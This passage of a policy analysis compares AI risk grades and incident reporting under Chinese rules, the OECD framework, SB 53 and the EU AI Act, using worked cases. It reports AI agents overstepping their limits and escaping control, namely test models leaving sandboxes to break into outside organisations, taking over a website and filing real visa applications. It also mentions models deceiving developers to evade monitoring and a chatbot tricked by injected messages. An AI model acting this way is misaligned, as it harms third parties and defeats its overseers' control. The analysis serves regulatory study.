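To choose a zone, an assessor considers what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people might run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer should judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after further training, since ordinary tests show only the minimum it can do. A downloadable model should therefore reach a threshold at lower capability than one that stays on its developer's servers.

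A model's rating depends partly on society's defences, so it can change while the model stays the same. For example, if software companies patch the flaws that a coding model is good at exploiting, the model becomes less dangerous. An incident's grade may change as investigators learn more, but later improvements in defence don't reduce the damage already done.

Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement of the four considerations rather than a formula, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. A company may also find reasons to choose the zone that lets it release its product.

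Still, at least one recent release followed the staged approach. Vetted security partners first evaluated the GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions because of dual-use risks. Wider access followed, and the developer published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

For downloadable models, the timing of the test matters more than the number of levels on the scale. The fifteen models were already open-source when CAICT published its results, so a red-zone rating could no longer have stopped their release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that if a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, only the wider ecosystem can respond, such as hosting platforms and the companies that build on the model.

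### Thresholds tied to registration

Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators make this kind of planning compulsory by requiring "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits to particular safeguards if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. For example, a company might promise to keep a model on its own servers if the model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon.

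Regulators could add the requirement to China's registration system for generative AI. To register a service, a provider must already document its training data and monitoring plans, and its model must pass an assessment of 31 security risks. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring a safety policy as part of the documentation and adding tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that the company would have a plan before the model reached them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) made a related proposal to register systems whose computing and reasoning abilities reached a certain threshold.

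The proposal fits the first two of China's four emergency phases. During prevention and preparedness, the company sets thresholds and chooses the safeguards it will apply if a model crosses one. During monitoring and early warning, it regularly tests its models against those thresholds. The response and recovery phases need other measures, such as suspending access to the model and holding investigations that don't assign blame.

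Zhang and colleagues' main argument for compulsion is that voluntary promises have a poor record. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the safety framework they promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

A threshold can cover only dangers that someone has anticipated and can measure, so a safety policy may be of little use against a novel threat. The policy also depends on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies keeping their word. Government-run systems can become rigid, and companies that audit themselves may hide or underreport problems.

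The registration system applies to services offered to the public, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally or releases only as a download. Also, if each developer sets its own thresholds, one company's second threshold could be equivalent to another's first or third. A regulator could check whether each company had followed its own policy, but would struggle to compare how dangerous their models are.

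A company's own safeguards may not be enough for some capabilities. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou wants strict criteria for using this power, and shared capability thresholds could serve as some of them.

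### What California and New York require

Two American state laws already use parts of this approach, as does the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Before any incident | Large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers publish and implement a similar framework |
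| Fastest deadline for incident reports | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer must have a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take if a model passes one of its thresholds. The developer must also follow that framework. Both duties apply even if its models have never caused harm.

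SB 53's 24-hour deadline for incident reports applies only when an incident puts someone in imminent danger, though no one needs to have been hurt yet. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or other harm that has already occurred. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

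Neither Chinese finding would therefore have triggered an incident report in California on the test results alone. A large developer that got the same results for its own model would instead have to check them against its published thresholds. The RAISE Act probably works the same way, since Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to SB 53's.

### Why a risk grade can't serve as an incident grade

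A hurried official could easily confuse China's two scales, because their numbers run in opposite directions and some of the names overlap.

| Number | Risk level in Framework 2.0 | Level in the incident standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Particularly major |
| 2 | Moderate | Major |
| 3 | Considerable | Relatively major |
| 4 | Major | General |
| 5 | Extremely serious | None |

A "major" risk is thus level 4 on the risk scale, while a "major" incident is level 2 on the incident scale. Renumbering the levels wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because a risk grade covers everything a system might do and an incident grade covers only one thing that happened.

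Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of a Level 4 incident with it and a 0.01% chance of a Level 1 incident. On average, there will be ten Level 4 incidents a year and one Level 1 incident every ten years. The chance of no Level 1 incident in a given year is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so in most years an official who judged the agent by its incidents would consider it a minor nuisance. But if officials graded every incident by the agent's risk, they would report about ten minor incidents a year as disasters.

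The grades also lead to different actions. If officials graded a worrying test result as a Level 1 incident, the province would take command even though there was no damage to contain, and the developer would still make the most urgent decision, which is whether to release the model.

An incident can still be a reason to reconsider a risk grade. If an agent copied itself to a rented server without permission and ran up a bill of 2,000 yuan, the incident would be Level 4 at most. But it would show that the agent could obtain computing power by itself, which none of the agents in the Shanghai AI Lab study had done outside their test cluster.

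## Do Chinese incident grades fit the OECD's AI incident framework?

A Chinese incident report contains enough information to fill in about two thirds of the OECD's form for AI incidents, but it has no field for AI's role in the incident. Chinese grades don't convert into the OECD's severity terms, because the two schemes can rank the same pair of incidents in opposite orders. Governments could still compare incidents by sharing facts, such as how many people died or had their data stolen, while keeping their own grades.

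China is not an OECD member and doesn't have to use the OECD's AI incident framework. The OECD's database of AI policies lists the framework as non-binding in its entry *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, so members don't have to use it either.

### What the OECD counts as an AI incident

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must be of at least one of four kinds:

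- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

These cover more than they seem to. Misinformation and hate speech belong under rights, and financial losses under property.

The OECD has five terms for how bad an event is:

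| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | The event could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses belong here. |
| Serious AI hazard | It could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster. |
| AI incident | At least one of the four harms has occurred. |
| Serious AI incident | Someone has died, or one of the harms is serious. A disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible. |
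| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. |

The Chinese definition requires damage to a network, its data or its applications, while the OECD's requires AI to be involved, so each covers events that the other leaves out. The hospital ransomware attack was Level 2 under the CAC's grading guide, but it counts as an AI incident under the OECD's definition only if AI played a part. The cancelled grid command has no Chinese grade, but the OECD would probably call it a serious AI hazard.

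Fraud shows the same difference. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who gave 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to pose as the actor Brad Pitt. Her loss, more than 6 million yuan, is above the CAC's figure for Level 3. But CMS reads the Chinese definition as excluding fraud against individuals, so a Chinese regulator might never grade the case.

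The words "series of events" also let a reporter treat many small harms as one incident. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents could accumulate into a serious one, so someone could report the 1,150 small OpenClaw deletions imagined earlier as a single incident. But the OECD, like the CAC, has no rule for deciding which events belong together, so two reporters could include different events in the same incident.

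### What the reporting form contains

The OECD followed its definitions with a reporting framework in early 2025. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including an AI incident database and a portal for product recalls, and keeps 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the schemes, and the other nineteen filled gaps.

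The criteria fall into eight dimensions: incident metadata (9), harm details (4), people and planet (3), economic context (4), data and input (1), the AI model (3), task and output (2), and other information (3). Only seven criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- type of harm.

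The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional, so a valid report could omit all three.

The reporter chooses a severity from the five terms above or writes in another. The options for harm are physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, public interest (including critical infrastructure) and human rights, and the reporter can also write in others. Numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected go in a separate, optional field.

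The field for how the AI relates to the incident has six main options, and a reporter can tick several. The system may have caused the incident directly, contributed to it or failed to act. People may have relied on it too heavily or misused it, or they may have made an error in building or operating it. Or the system may have worked as intended but broken the law.

The OECD form records cause and harm separately, which the Chinese categories do not. The delivery company whose agent deleted its customer database could tick "direct cause" in one field and economic harm in another, instead of choosing between misoperation and data loss.

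### Has anyone adopted it?

Perset and colleagues designed the framework to complement national reporting schemes, not replace them, and they encourage national authorities to test it. There is no clear public record of a government piloting or adopting it in 2026, or of the OECD revising it. Perset and colleagues thank experts including officials from India and Singapore, which are not OECD members, but nobody from a Chinese institution.

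The framework has had more influence on the OECD's own news monitor, which uses many of the framework's fields as search filters. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's contents into fourteen themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

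The OECD monitor's entries are records of news coverage, not reports from operators. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models classify each news event and then the individual articles about it. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard, even if it was first classified as an incident. The OECD was also developing a way for people to submit reports using the framework. An incident that a Chinese company reported only to the CAC would not appear in the monitor unless a news outlet covered it.

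### Comparing the two reports field by field

This table compares the 29 OECD criteria with the contents of a report under China's reporting measures, including the official form that Yang translated. "Direct" means someone could copy the answer across, and "conversion" means they would have to interpret or complete it.

| OECD criteria | Nearest item in a Chinese report | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Description (mandatory) | Brief course of events | Direct |
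| Submitter (mandatory) | Reporter's name, organisation and phone number | Direct |
| Date; country | Time and place | Direct |
| Amount of harm | Impact and harm | Direct, if the operator gives figures |
| Actions taken; additional information | Measures and their effects; other circumstances | Direct |
| Title (mandatory) | Organisation and type of incident | Conversion |
| Severity (mandatory) | Grade | Conversion |
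| Type of harm (mandatory) | Type of incident; impact and harm | Conversion |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | The report itself, if the authorities release it | Conversion |
| Name of AI system; its developer or deployer | Affected system; organisation | Conversion |
| Wrongful use; steps to reproduce | Leads on attackers, their route and vulnerabilities | Conversion |
| People affected; industry; business function; critical infrastructure | Details of the organisation, system and harm | Conversion |
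| AI's relation to the incident (mandatory) | None | No counterpart |
| Effects on human rights; AI principles concerned | None | No counterpart |
| Role of training data, the model, or several AI systems interacting | None | No counterpart |
| Breadth of deployment; usage rights; task; autonomy | None | No counterpart |

By this count, seven criteria carry over directly, twelve need conversion and ten have no Chinese counterpart. Another reader might classify a few of them differently, and a thorough Chinese operator could report any of the missing facts in free text. But the only mandatory OECD criterion among the ten without a counterpart is the one that establishes whether the event was an AI incident.

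The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents partly covers individual rights. It counts damage to individuals' lawful rights and interests as a harm that can make an event an incident, but its grading criteria name national security, company networks, production and the economy, not individual rights. On health, the form doesn't prompt operators to report deaths, though they can describe them in the box for impact and harm.

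Conversely, the OECD form has no rating for the importance of the affected object. Its nearest equivalents are a checkbox for critical infrastructure and a field for how widely the AI system is used. The form also lacks fields for the length of an outage, ransom demands and how the incident may develop. Officials need this information during an emergency, although researchers may not need it a year later.

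The OECD form doesn't record views, reposts or how many hours content stayed on a homepage either. The number of people affected is a poor substitute, since most people who see a false post suffer no harm. Even if the form had a field for views, Chinese officials and OECD reporters would disagree about which posts to count. Chinese officials could record a chatbot's criticism of the Party as unlawful content, while an OECD reporter might treat an AI system's suppression of the same criticism as a rights violation.

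### A leak from a health chatbot

Suppose a Chinese company runs a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. On 3 March an intruder copies 12 million users' conversations. The company reports a data leak to the provincial CAC and grades it Level 2 because the leak affects at least 10 million people. It has taken the service offline and estimates its direct loss at 3 million yuan. The company doesn't yet know how the intruder got the data.

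An official who tried to complete the OECD form from this report would get the following result:

| OECD field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Leak of conversations from a health chatbot |
| Description | An intruder copied 12 million users' conversations. |
| AI's relation to the incident | **Blank** |
| Submitter | The company that deployed the system |
| Supporting material | **Blank**, unless the CAC releases the report |
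| Severity | At least "incident"; "serious incident" requires a judgement |
| Type of harm | Human rights (privacy); psychological and reputational harm **blank** |
| Amount of harm | 12 million people; 3 million yuan; deaths and injuries **blank** |
| Date and country | 3 March; China |
| AI system | Name of the chatbot; model version **blank** |
| Developer | **Blank**, if another company built the model |
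| People affected | Consumers; whether they include children **blank** |
| Critical infrastructure | Unclear |
| Role of training data, the model or other AI systems | **Blank** |
| Autonomy and breadth of deployment | **Blank** |
| Actions taken | Service taken offline |

The company is not an operator of critical information infrastructure in China, but the incident might count as affecting critical infrastructure under the OECD's framework, because its list of critical functions includes healthcare.

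The most important missing detail is how AI relates to the incident. If the intruder used a stolen password to open an ordinary database, AI did not cause the harm, and the same breach could have happened at a company that doesn't use AI. If the intruder instead typed messages that tricked the chatbot into printing other people's conversations, the leak is an AI incident involving both a malfunction and misuse. China grades the leak Level 2 in both cases. The company's final report must cover the cause and could settle the question, but it may not be due until weeks after the first report.

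Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that three US agencies, in recent guidance, distinguish control incidents, in which AI is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The agencies exclude cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, so the tricked chatbot would not qualify, but an agent that published the conversations on its own initiative could.

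One case fits none of the Chinese categories well. An Anthropic model being tested was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods in 2026. Nobody had hacked the model, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident. Under the Chinese definition, the harm may have been too small for it to count as an incident of any grade.

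### Why "serious" and "major" are not equivalent

The first obstacle is translation, because English names for the Chinese levels vary. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the draft generative AI guide, for example, calls Level 3 "moderate". Using the level numbers avoids this confusion but does not align the scales themselves.

In one hypothetical incident, an AI agent takes down a payment system that counts as critical infrastructure. Engineers fully restore it after six hours, and nobody suffers a serious loss. In another, a chatbot's advice leads to one person's death.

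| | Chinese grade | OECD severity |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour outage, fully restored | Level 1, under the CAC's guide | AI incident |
| One death | Level 4 under the 2007 rule, if it counts at all | Serious AI incident |

The outage gets Level 1, the highest Chinese grade, but it doesn't meet the OECD's test for serious disruption because it was reversible. The death is serious by the OECD's definition but gets Level 4, the lowest Chinese grade. No conversion from Chinese levels to OECD terms can fit both cases and keep the levels in order, because it would have to give Level 1 a milder term than Level 4.

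Level 1 isn't equivalent to "AI disaster" either. A direct loss of 100 million yuan is enough for Level 1, but few provinces would struggle to cope with it. An AI disaster in a small town could cause a much smaller loss.

The OECD's term is also flexible, since Perset and Aranda write that each jurisdiction may define seriousness differently. China could declare every Level 1 and Level 2 incident "serious" without contradicting them, and another country could set a threshold ten times higher. Laws already vary at least that much. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites a threshold of more than $1 billion in property damage in California's SB 53, about seventy times the CAC's loss figure for Level 1. The EU's rules for financial firms include a threshold of 100,000 euros, well below the CAC's figure for Level 3.

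A common scale wouldn't necessarily solve this. Gomez and colleagues applied one set of criteria, including a severity scale, to ten incidents. Two of these, a wave of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, scored Level 3 in several harm categories but never reached Level 4 ("severe") in any, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. The scale had no way to combine harms across categories and no good description of distress or lost dignity.

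The two systems also differ in who chooses the label. A Chinese operator grades its own incident under threat of penalties, whereas the OECD framework is open to victims, journalists and researchers. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have no standard method for assessing severity. Even the OECD's monitor has used severity labels, such as "injury" and "death", that differ from those in its reporting framework.

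### What a shared record would need

Two governments can compare incidents without agreeing on a scale if they record the same facts. Seven fields would probably be enough:

| Shared field | Entry for the health chatbot | Already in the Chinese report? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role: source, tool, target or none | Not yet known | No |
| Stage: hazard, near miss or actual harm | Actual harm | Yes, by definition |
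| Harm in plain units | 12 million people's health data; 3 million yuan; deaths and injuries not yet known | Partly |
| Dates and countries | 3 March; China | Yes |
| Model and version, developer and operator | Operator only | Partly |
| Number of separate events combined | One | No |
| Original grade and name of the scale | Level 2, CAC grading guide | Yes |

The field for AI's role would separate ordinary database thefts from model failures. The model's name and version would let officials notice that a fault in one country has already appeared in another. From the number of events, they could tell whether a large total came from one failure or a thousand.

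The record should include the original grade to show how the reporting country responded, not as a measure for others to adopt. It should also name the scale used, because even two Chinese guides can grade the same leak differently.

With these facts, each government could apply its own thresholds to a foreign incident. If a French chatbot leaked the health data of 12 million people, a Chinese official could see that the leak would be Level 2 in China. A French official could likewise judge whether the Chinese leak was serious by French standards.

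Some incidents still could not be ranked on the facts alone. A leak affecting 12 million people is larger than a similar one affecting 3 million, but the number of people affected doesn't show whether it is worse than one death. Without a shared scale, one incident clearly outranks another only if it is at least as bad on every measure and worse on at least one. A complete ranking would require deciding how many leaked records are as bad as one death.

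The units also need common definitions. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI has counted users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured conversations with "disempowerment potential". These categories overlap, but the figures can't be added together or used to tell which company's users are worse off. Counts of "health data" could be similarly hard to compare if one country includes every question about a headache and another includes only medical records.

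Governments may be more willing to exchange a short record than a full report. Hoefer warns that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer, because it shows what a company knew and when. The seven fields leave out attack routes, internal discussions and the names of victims. They would still reveal which company's model failed, and a government might want to withhold that information about a domestic company.

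## Would the same incident be reportable in China and under the EU AI Act?

Many incidents would be reportable in China or under the EU AI Act, but not both. If an AI agent takes down a critical payment system for six hours, that is a reportable Level 1 incident in China, but the EU AI Act requires no report as long as engineers fully restore the system. A death after conversations with a chatbot can be reportable in the EU but not in China. China also requires the report from whoever runs the damaged network, while the EU requires it from the provider, usually the company that developed the AI.

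### Two sets of EU rules

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both depend on the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
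- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*High-risk systems* have listed uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, or belong to regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 73, their providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a copy of the legal text, gives three deadlines. Each runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

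- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of individuals' legal protections across several EU countries;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

These deadlines are the latest a provider can report. It must report immediately once it has established that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The first report can be incomplete.

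*General-purpose models with systemic risk* are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this category. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no limit in days. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes this duty.

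The time limits come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues point out that companies that don't sign must show equivalent compliance by other means. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. As in Article 73, they have 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

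Article 73 has no five-day limit, and Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches among the harms. The Code comes closest on cybersecurity breaches to the Chinese definition, which is about damage to networks and data.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties for systemic-risk models began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

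The status of Article 73 is less clear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, did not change that date. But the Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk.

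In *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, Digital Policy Alert interprets the Omnibus as applying Article 73 to some product-related systems since August 2026. That follows from Article 73's application date, but it's hard to find a system that would be covered. Until Article 6 applies, no system is clearly high-risk in law. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that reach the market before the postponed dates, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider therefore probably has no duty to report under Article 73 yet, although a cautious one might report anyway.

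Even when the EU reporting duty applies, it will be narrow for some AI systems. For an AI medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already cover deaths and injuries.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it will normally report to the AI Office, which then informs the national authority. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and regulated products.

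### The guidance is still a draft

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It announced a draft that September and invited comments until November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

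The draft handles failures of AI behaviour more easily than the Chinese categories do. A malfunction can include a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a database fits this, so nobody has to choose between "technical failure" and "misoperation". The malfunction must still lead to one of the four harms.

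DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or loosely described, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. The CAC's grading guide measures outages in minutes and hours, while the EU definition only requires a disruption to be serious and irreversible.

The Commission has published a separate reporting template for systemic-risk models. It states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

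### How the duties compare

| | China's reporting measures | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU: systemic-risk models (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operator of the affected network | Provider of the AI system | Provider of the model |
| Trigger | Incident at Level 3 or worse | Serious incident | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Unit of harm | People, yuan, hours, views | Type and seriousness of harm, with no minimum numbers | Same as for high-risk systems |
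| Causal link to AI | Not needed | Established or reasonably likely; suspected, for a death | Established or reasonably suspected |
| First deadline | 1 to 4 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Provincial CAC, for most companies | National authority, or the AI Office in some cases | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Event without harm | No report | No report | Usually no incident report, but other duties to assess risk |

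The "reasonably suspected" standard comes from the Code, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. Under this standard, a company doesn't have to prove how a model caused the harm before it reports. China's measures don't require that proof either, because the operator has to report a Level 3 outage whether an AI agent or a burst pipe caused it.

The Code gives the AI Office another way to learn about dangerous capabilities. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the Office a report on the model's systemic risks and the measures taken against them. A test showing that a model could write working attack code would belong in that report, even though the test harmed nobody. China's reporting measures don't include a similar report.

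### A yes-or-no test and a four-level scale

An EU provider first decides whether an incident is serious. If it is, the type of harm determines the deadline. The deadline is ten days whether one person dies or a hundred do, although Article 73 has a general provision that reporting times should reflect severity.

A Chinese operator must first assign the incident a severity level, because the level determines whether it has to report. Severity doesn't change the operator's own deadline, so an ordinary company has four hours whether a leak exposes one million people's data or a hundred million.

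The EU test requires less arithmetic and can cover incidents with few victims, but it doesn't rank reports. If the AI Office received 200 in a month, its staff would have to decide which to read first. The Chinese scale ranks incidents immediately, but a company that wrongly classifies an incident as Level 4 may not report it.

These examples, most of them hypothetical cases from earlier sections, show how far the results can differ:

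| Incident | China | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes down a critical payment system for six hours; engineers fully restore it | Level 1; report within 1 hour | No report, because the disruption was reversible |
| A chatbot built on a systemic-risk model contributes to a teenager's suicide | Probably not an incident, or Level 4 | Report to the AI Office within 10 days under the Code |
| An agent deletes a delivery company's customer database and stops deliveries for three days, at a cost of 5 million yuan | Level 3; the delivery company reports within 4 hours | Unclear whether lost records are serious harm to property |
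| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Not a network incident | Report within 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply |
| An operator cancels an agent's dangerous command to a power grid | No report | No report |

An incident that isn't reportable under the AI Act may still be reportable under other EU rules. Financial regulators have their own rules on outages, and data protection law generally requires a company to notify a regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours.

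### Agents that left their test environments

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission its first hard cases. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, after leaving a test environment. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

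Another case became public in September. Thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions in May and taken control of a German website. China's Ministry of State Security apparently commented on the same case. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission was investigating and had received an incident report from OpenAI. The incident report shows that the reporting channel works, but not that the law required OpenAI to report. Nobody is known to have died, and it is unclear whether taking over a website counts as serious harm to property. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits better.

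The Commission's inquiries have since become more formal. By 9 September, it had asked selected developers of the most advanced models for information, without naming them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

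Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

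### Does the research exemption apply?

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. If a model was still in development when it broke into another organisation's computers, its developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

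People familiar with the European Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support, because it requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its release or use. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address.

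Another possible answer is that Article 2(8) itself doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real computers belonging to real organisations. But the companies had meant to keep the tests isolated, and a court might not treat an accidental escape as a real-world test.

The exemption for research before release would be harder to claim if the company had already released the model it was testing. For an unreleased model, the exemption is a serious defence. If a ruling accepted it, a developer's most capable model could break into an outside organisation and the developer would have no duty under the AI Act to report it.

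Timing is a smaller obstacle. All the known incidents happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, but the duties for systemic-risk models had applied for a year by then. The companies might still dispute whether the Commission can fine them for conduct before that date.

### The same facts under Chinese rules

The table covers a hypothetical incident in which a Chinese developer's agent left its test environment and broke into a Chinese company's model-hosting platform. The damage is assumed because published accounts of the real cases don't include the losses needed for a Chinese severity grade. In this example, the platform is not critical infrastructure, and the break-in harmed its systems or data.

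| Assumed damage to the platform | Level under the CAC's guide | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs cost 300,000 yuan, with no large data leak | 4 | Nothing under the measures, on most lawyers' reading |
| The agent copies 1.2 million people's personal information | 3 | Report within 4 hours |
| Direct losses reach 25 million yuan | 2 | Report within 4 hours |
| The agent copies data that matters to national security | 3, 2 or 1, depending on the threat | Report within 4 hours |

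The platform would most naturally record a network attack, and it might not know for days that the intruder was another company's AI agent.

The developer probably wouldn't have to report the incident under the measures. Its own network still works, and an agent leaving a test environment doesn't by itself damage a system or data. TC260's generative AI guide doesn't require a report either, since it covers services and is voluntary. The developer might still have to answer to the police or compensate the platform.

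The research exemption would matter much less in China. The platform's duty to report depends on the damage to its network, so the platform would have to report a Level 3 incident even if the developer was doing pure research. In the EU, any duty to report would fall on the developer, and the exemption could remove it.

If the agent entered three organisations, as in Anthropic's case, each organisation would grade its own break-in. If all three graded theirs Level 4, the CAC might receive no report. An EU provider could describe all three break-ins in one report because they involved the same model.

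### What a company in both markets would file

In a hypothetical case, a company offers the same systemic-risk model in China and the EU. During a test, the model's agent gets into the company's own customer database and copies the records of 1.5 million people in China and 200,000 in the EU. This example assumes that the company has signed the Code, that the breach counts as serious and that the research exemption doesn't apply.

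| When | What the company files | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | First report of a Level 3 data incident | Provincial CAC |
| Within 72 hours | Notice of a personal data breach | EU data protection authority |
| Within 5 days | First report of a serious incident | AI Office |
| Every 4 weeks until resolved | Update | AI Office |
| Within 30 days of resolving it | Final report | Provincial CAC |
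| Within 60 days of resolving it | Final report | AI Office |

The company may also have to notify the people affected. If the agent had entered another company's database instead, that company would report to the CAC, and the model's provider would report to the AI Office.

### Where one report could not serve both

The first Chinese report is due almost five days before the one to the AI Office. After four hours, the company may know only that someone or something has copied a large number of records. That is enough to grade the leak, but according to the Future of Life Institute, a report under the Code must include the chain of events, the model's role and an analysis of the root cause. The Chinese report would therefore lack the information that matters most to the AI Office, and waiting for the analysis before filing it would miss the CAC's deadline.

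The report to the CAC needs to give the incident's level under the Chinese grading guide and the clause that justifies it, but the level is useful to the AI Office only as background. The basic facts, such as the dates, the number of people affected and the steps taken, can go into both reports.

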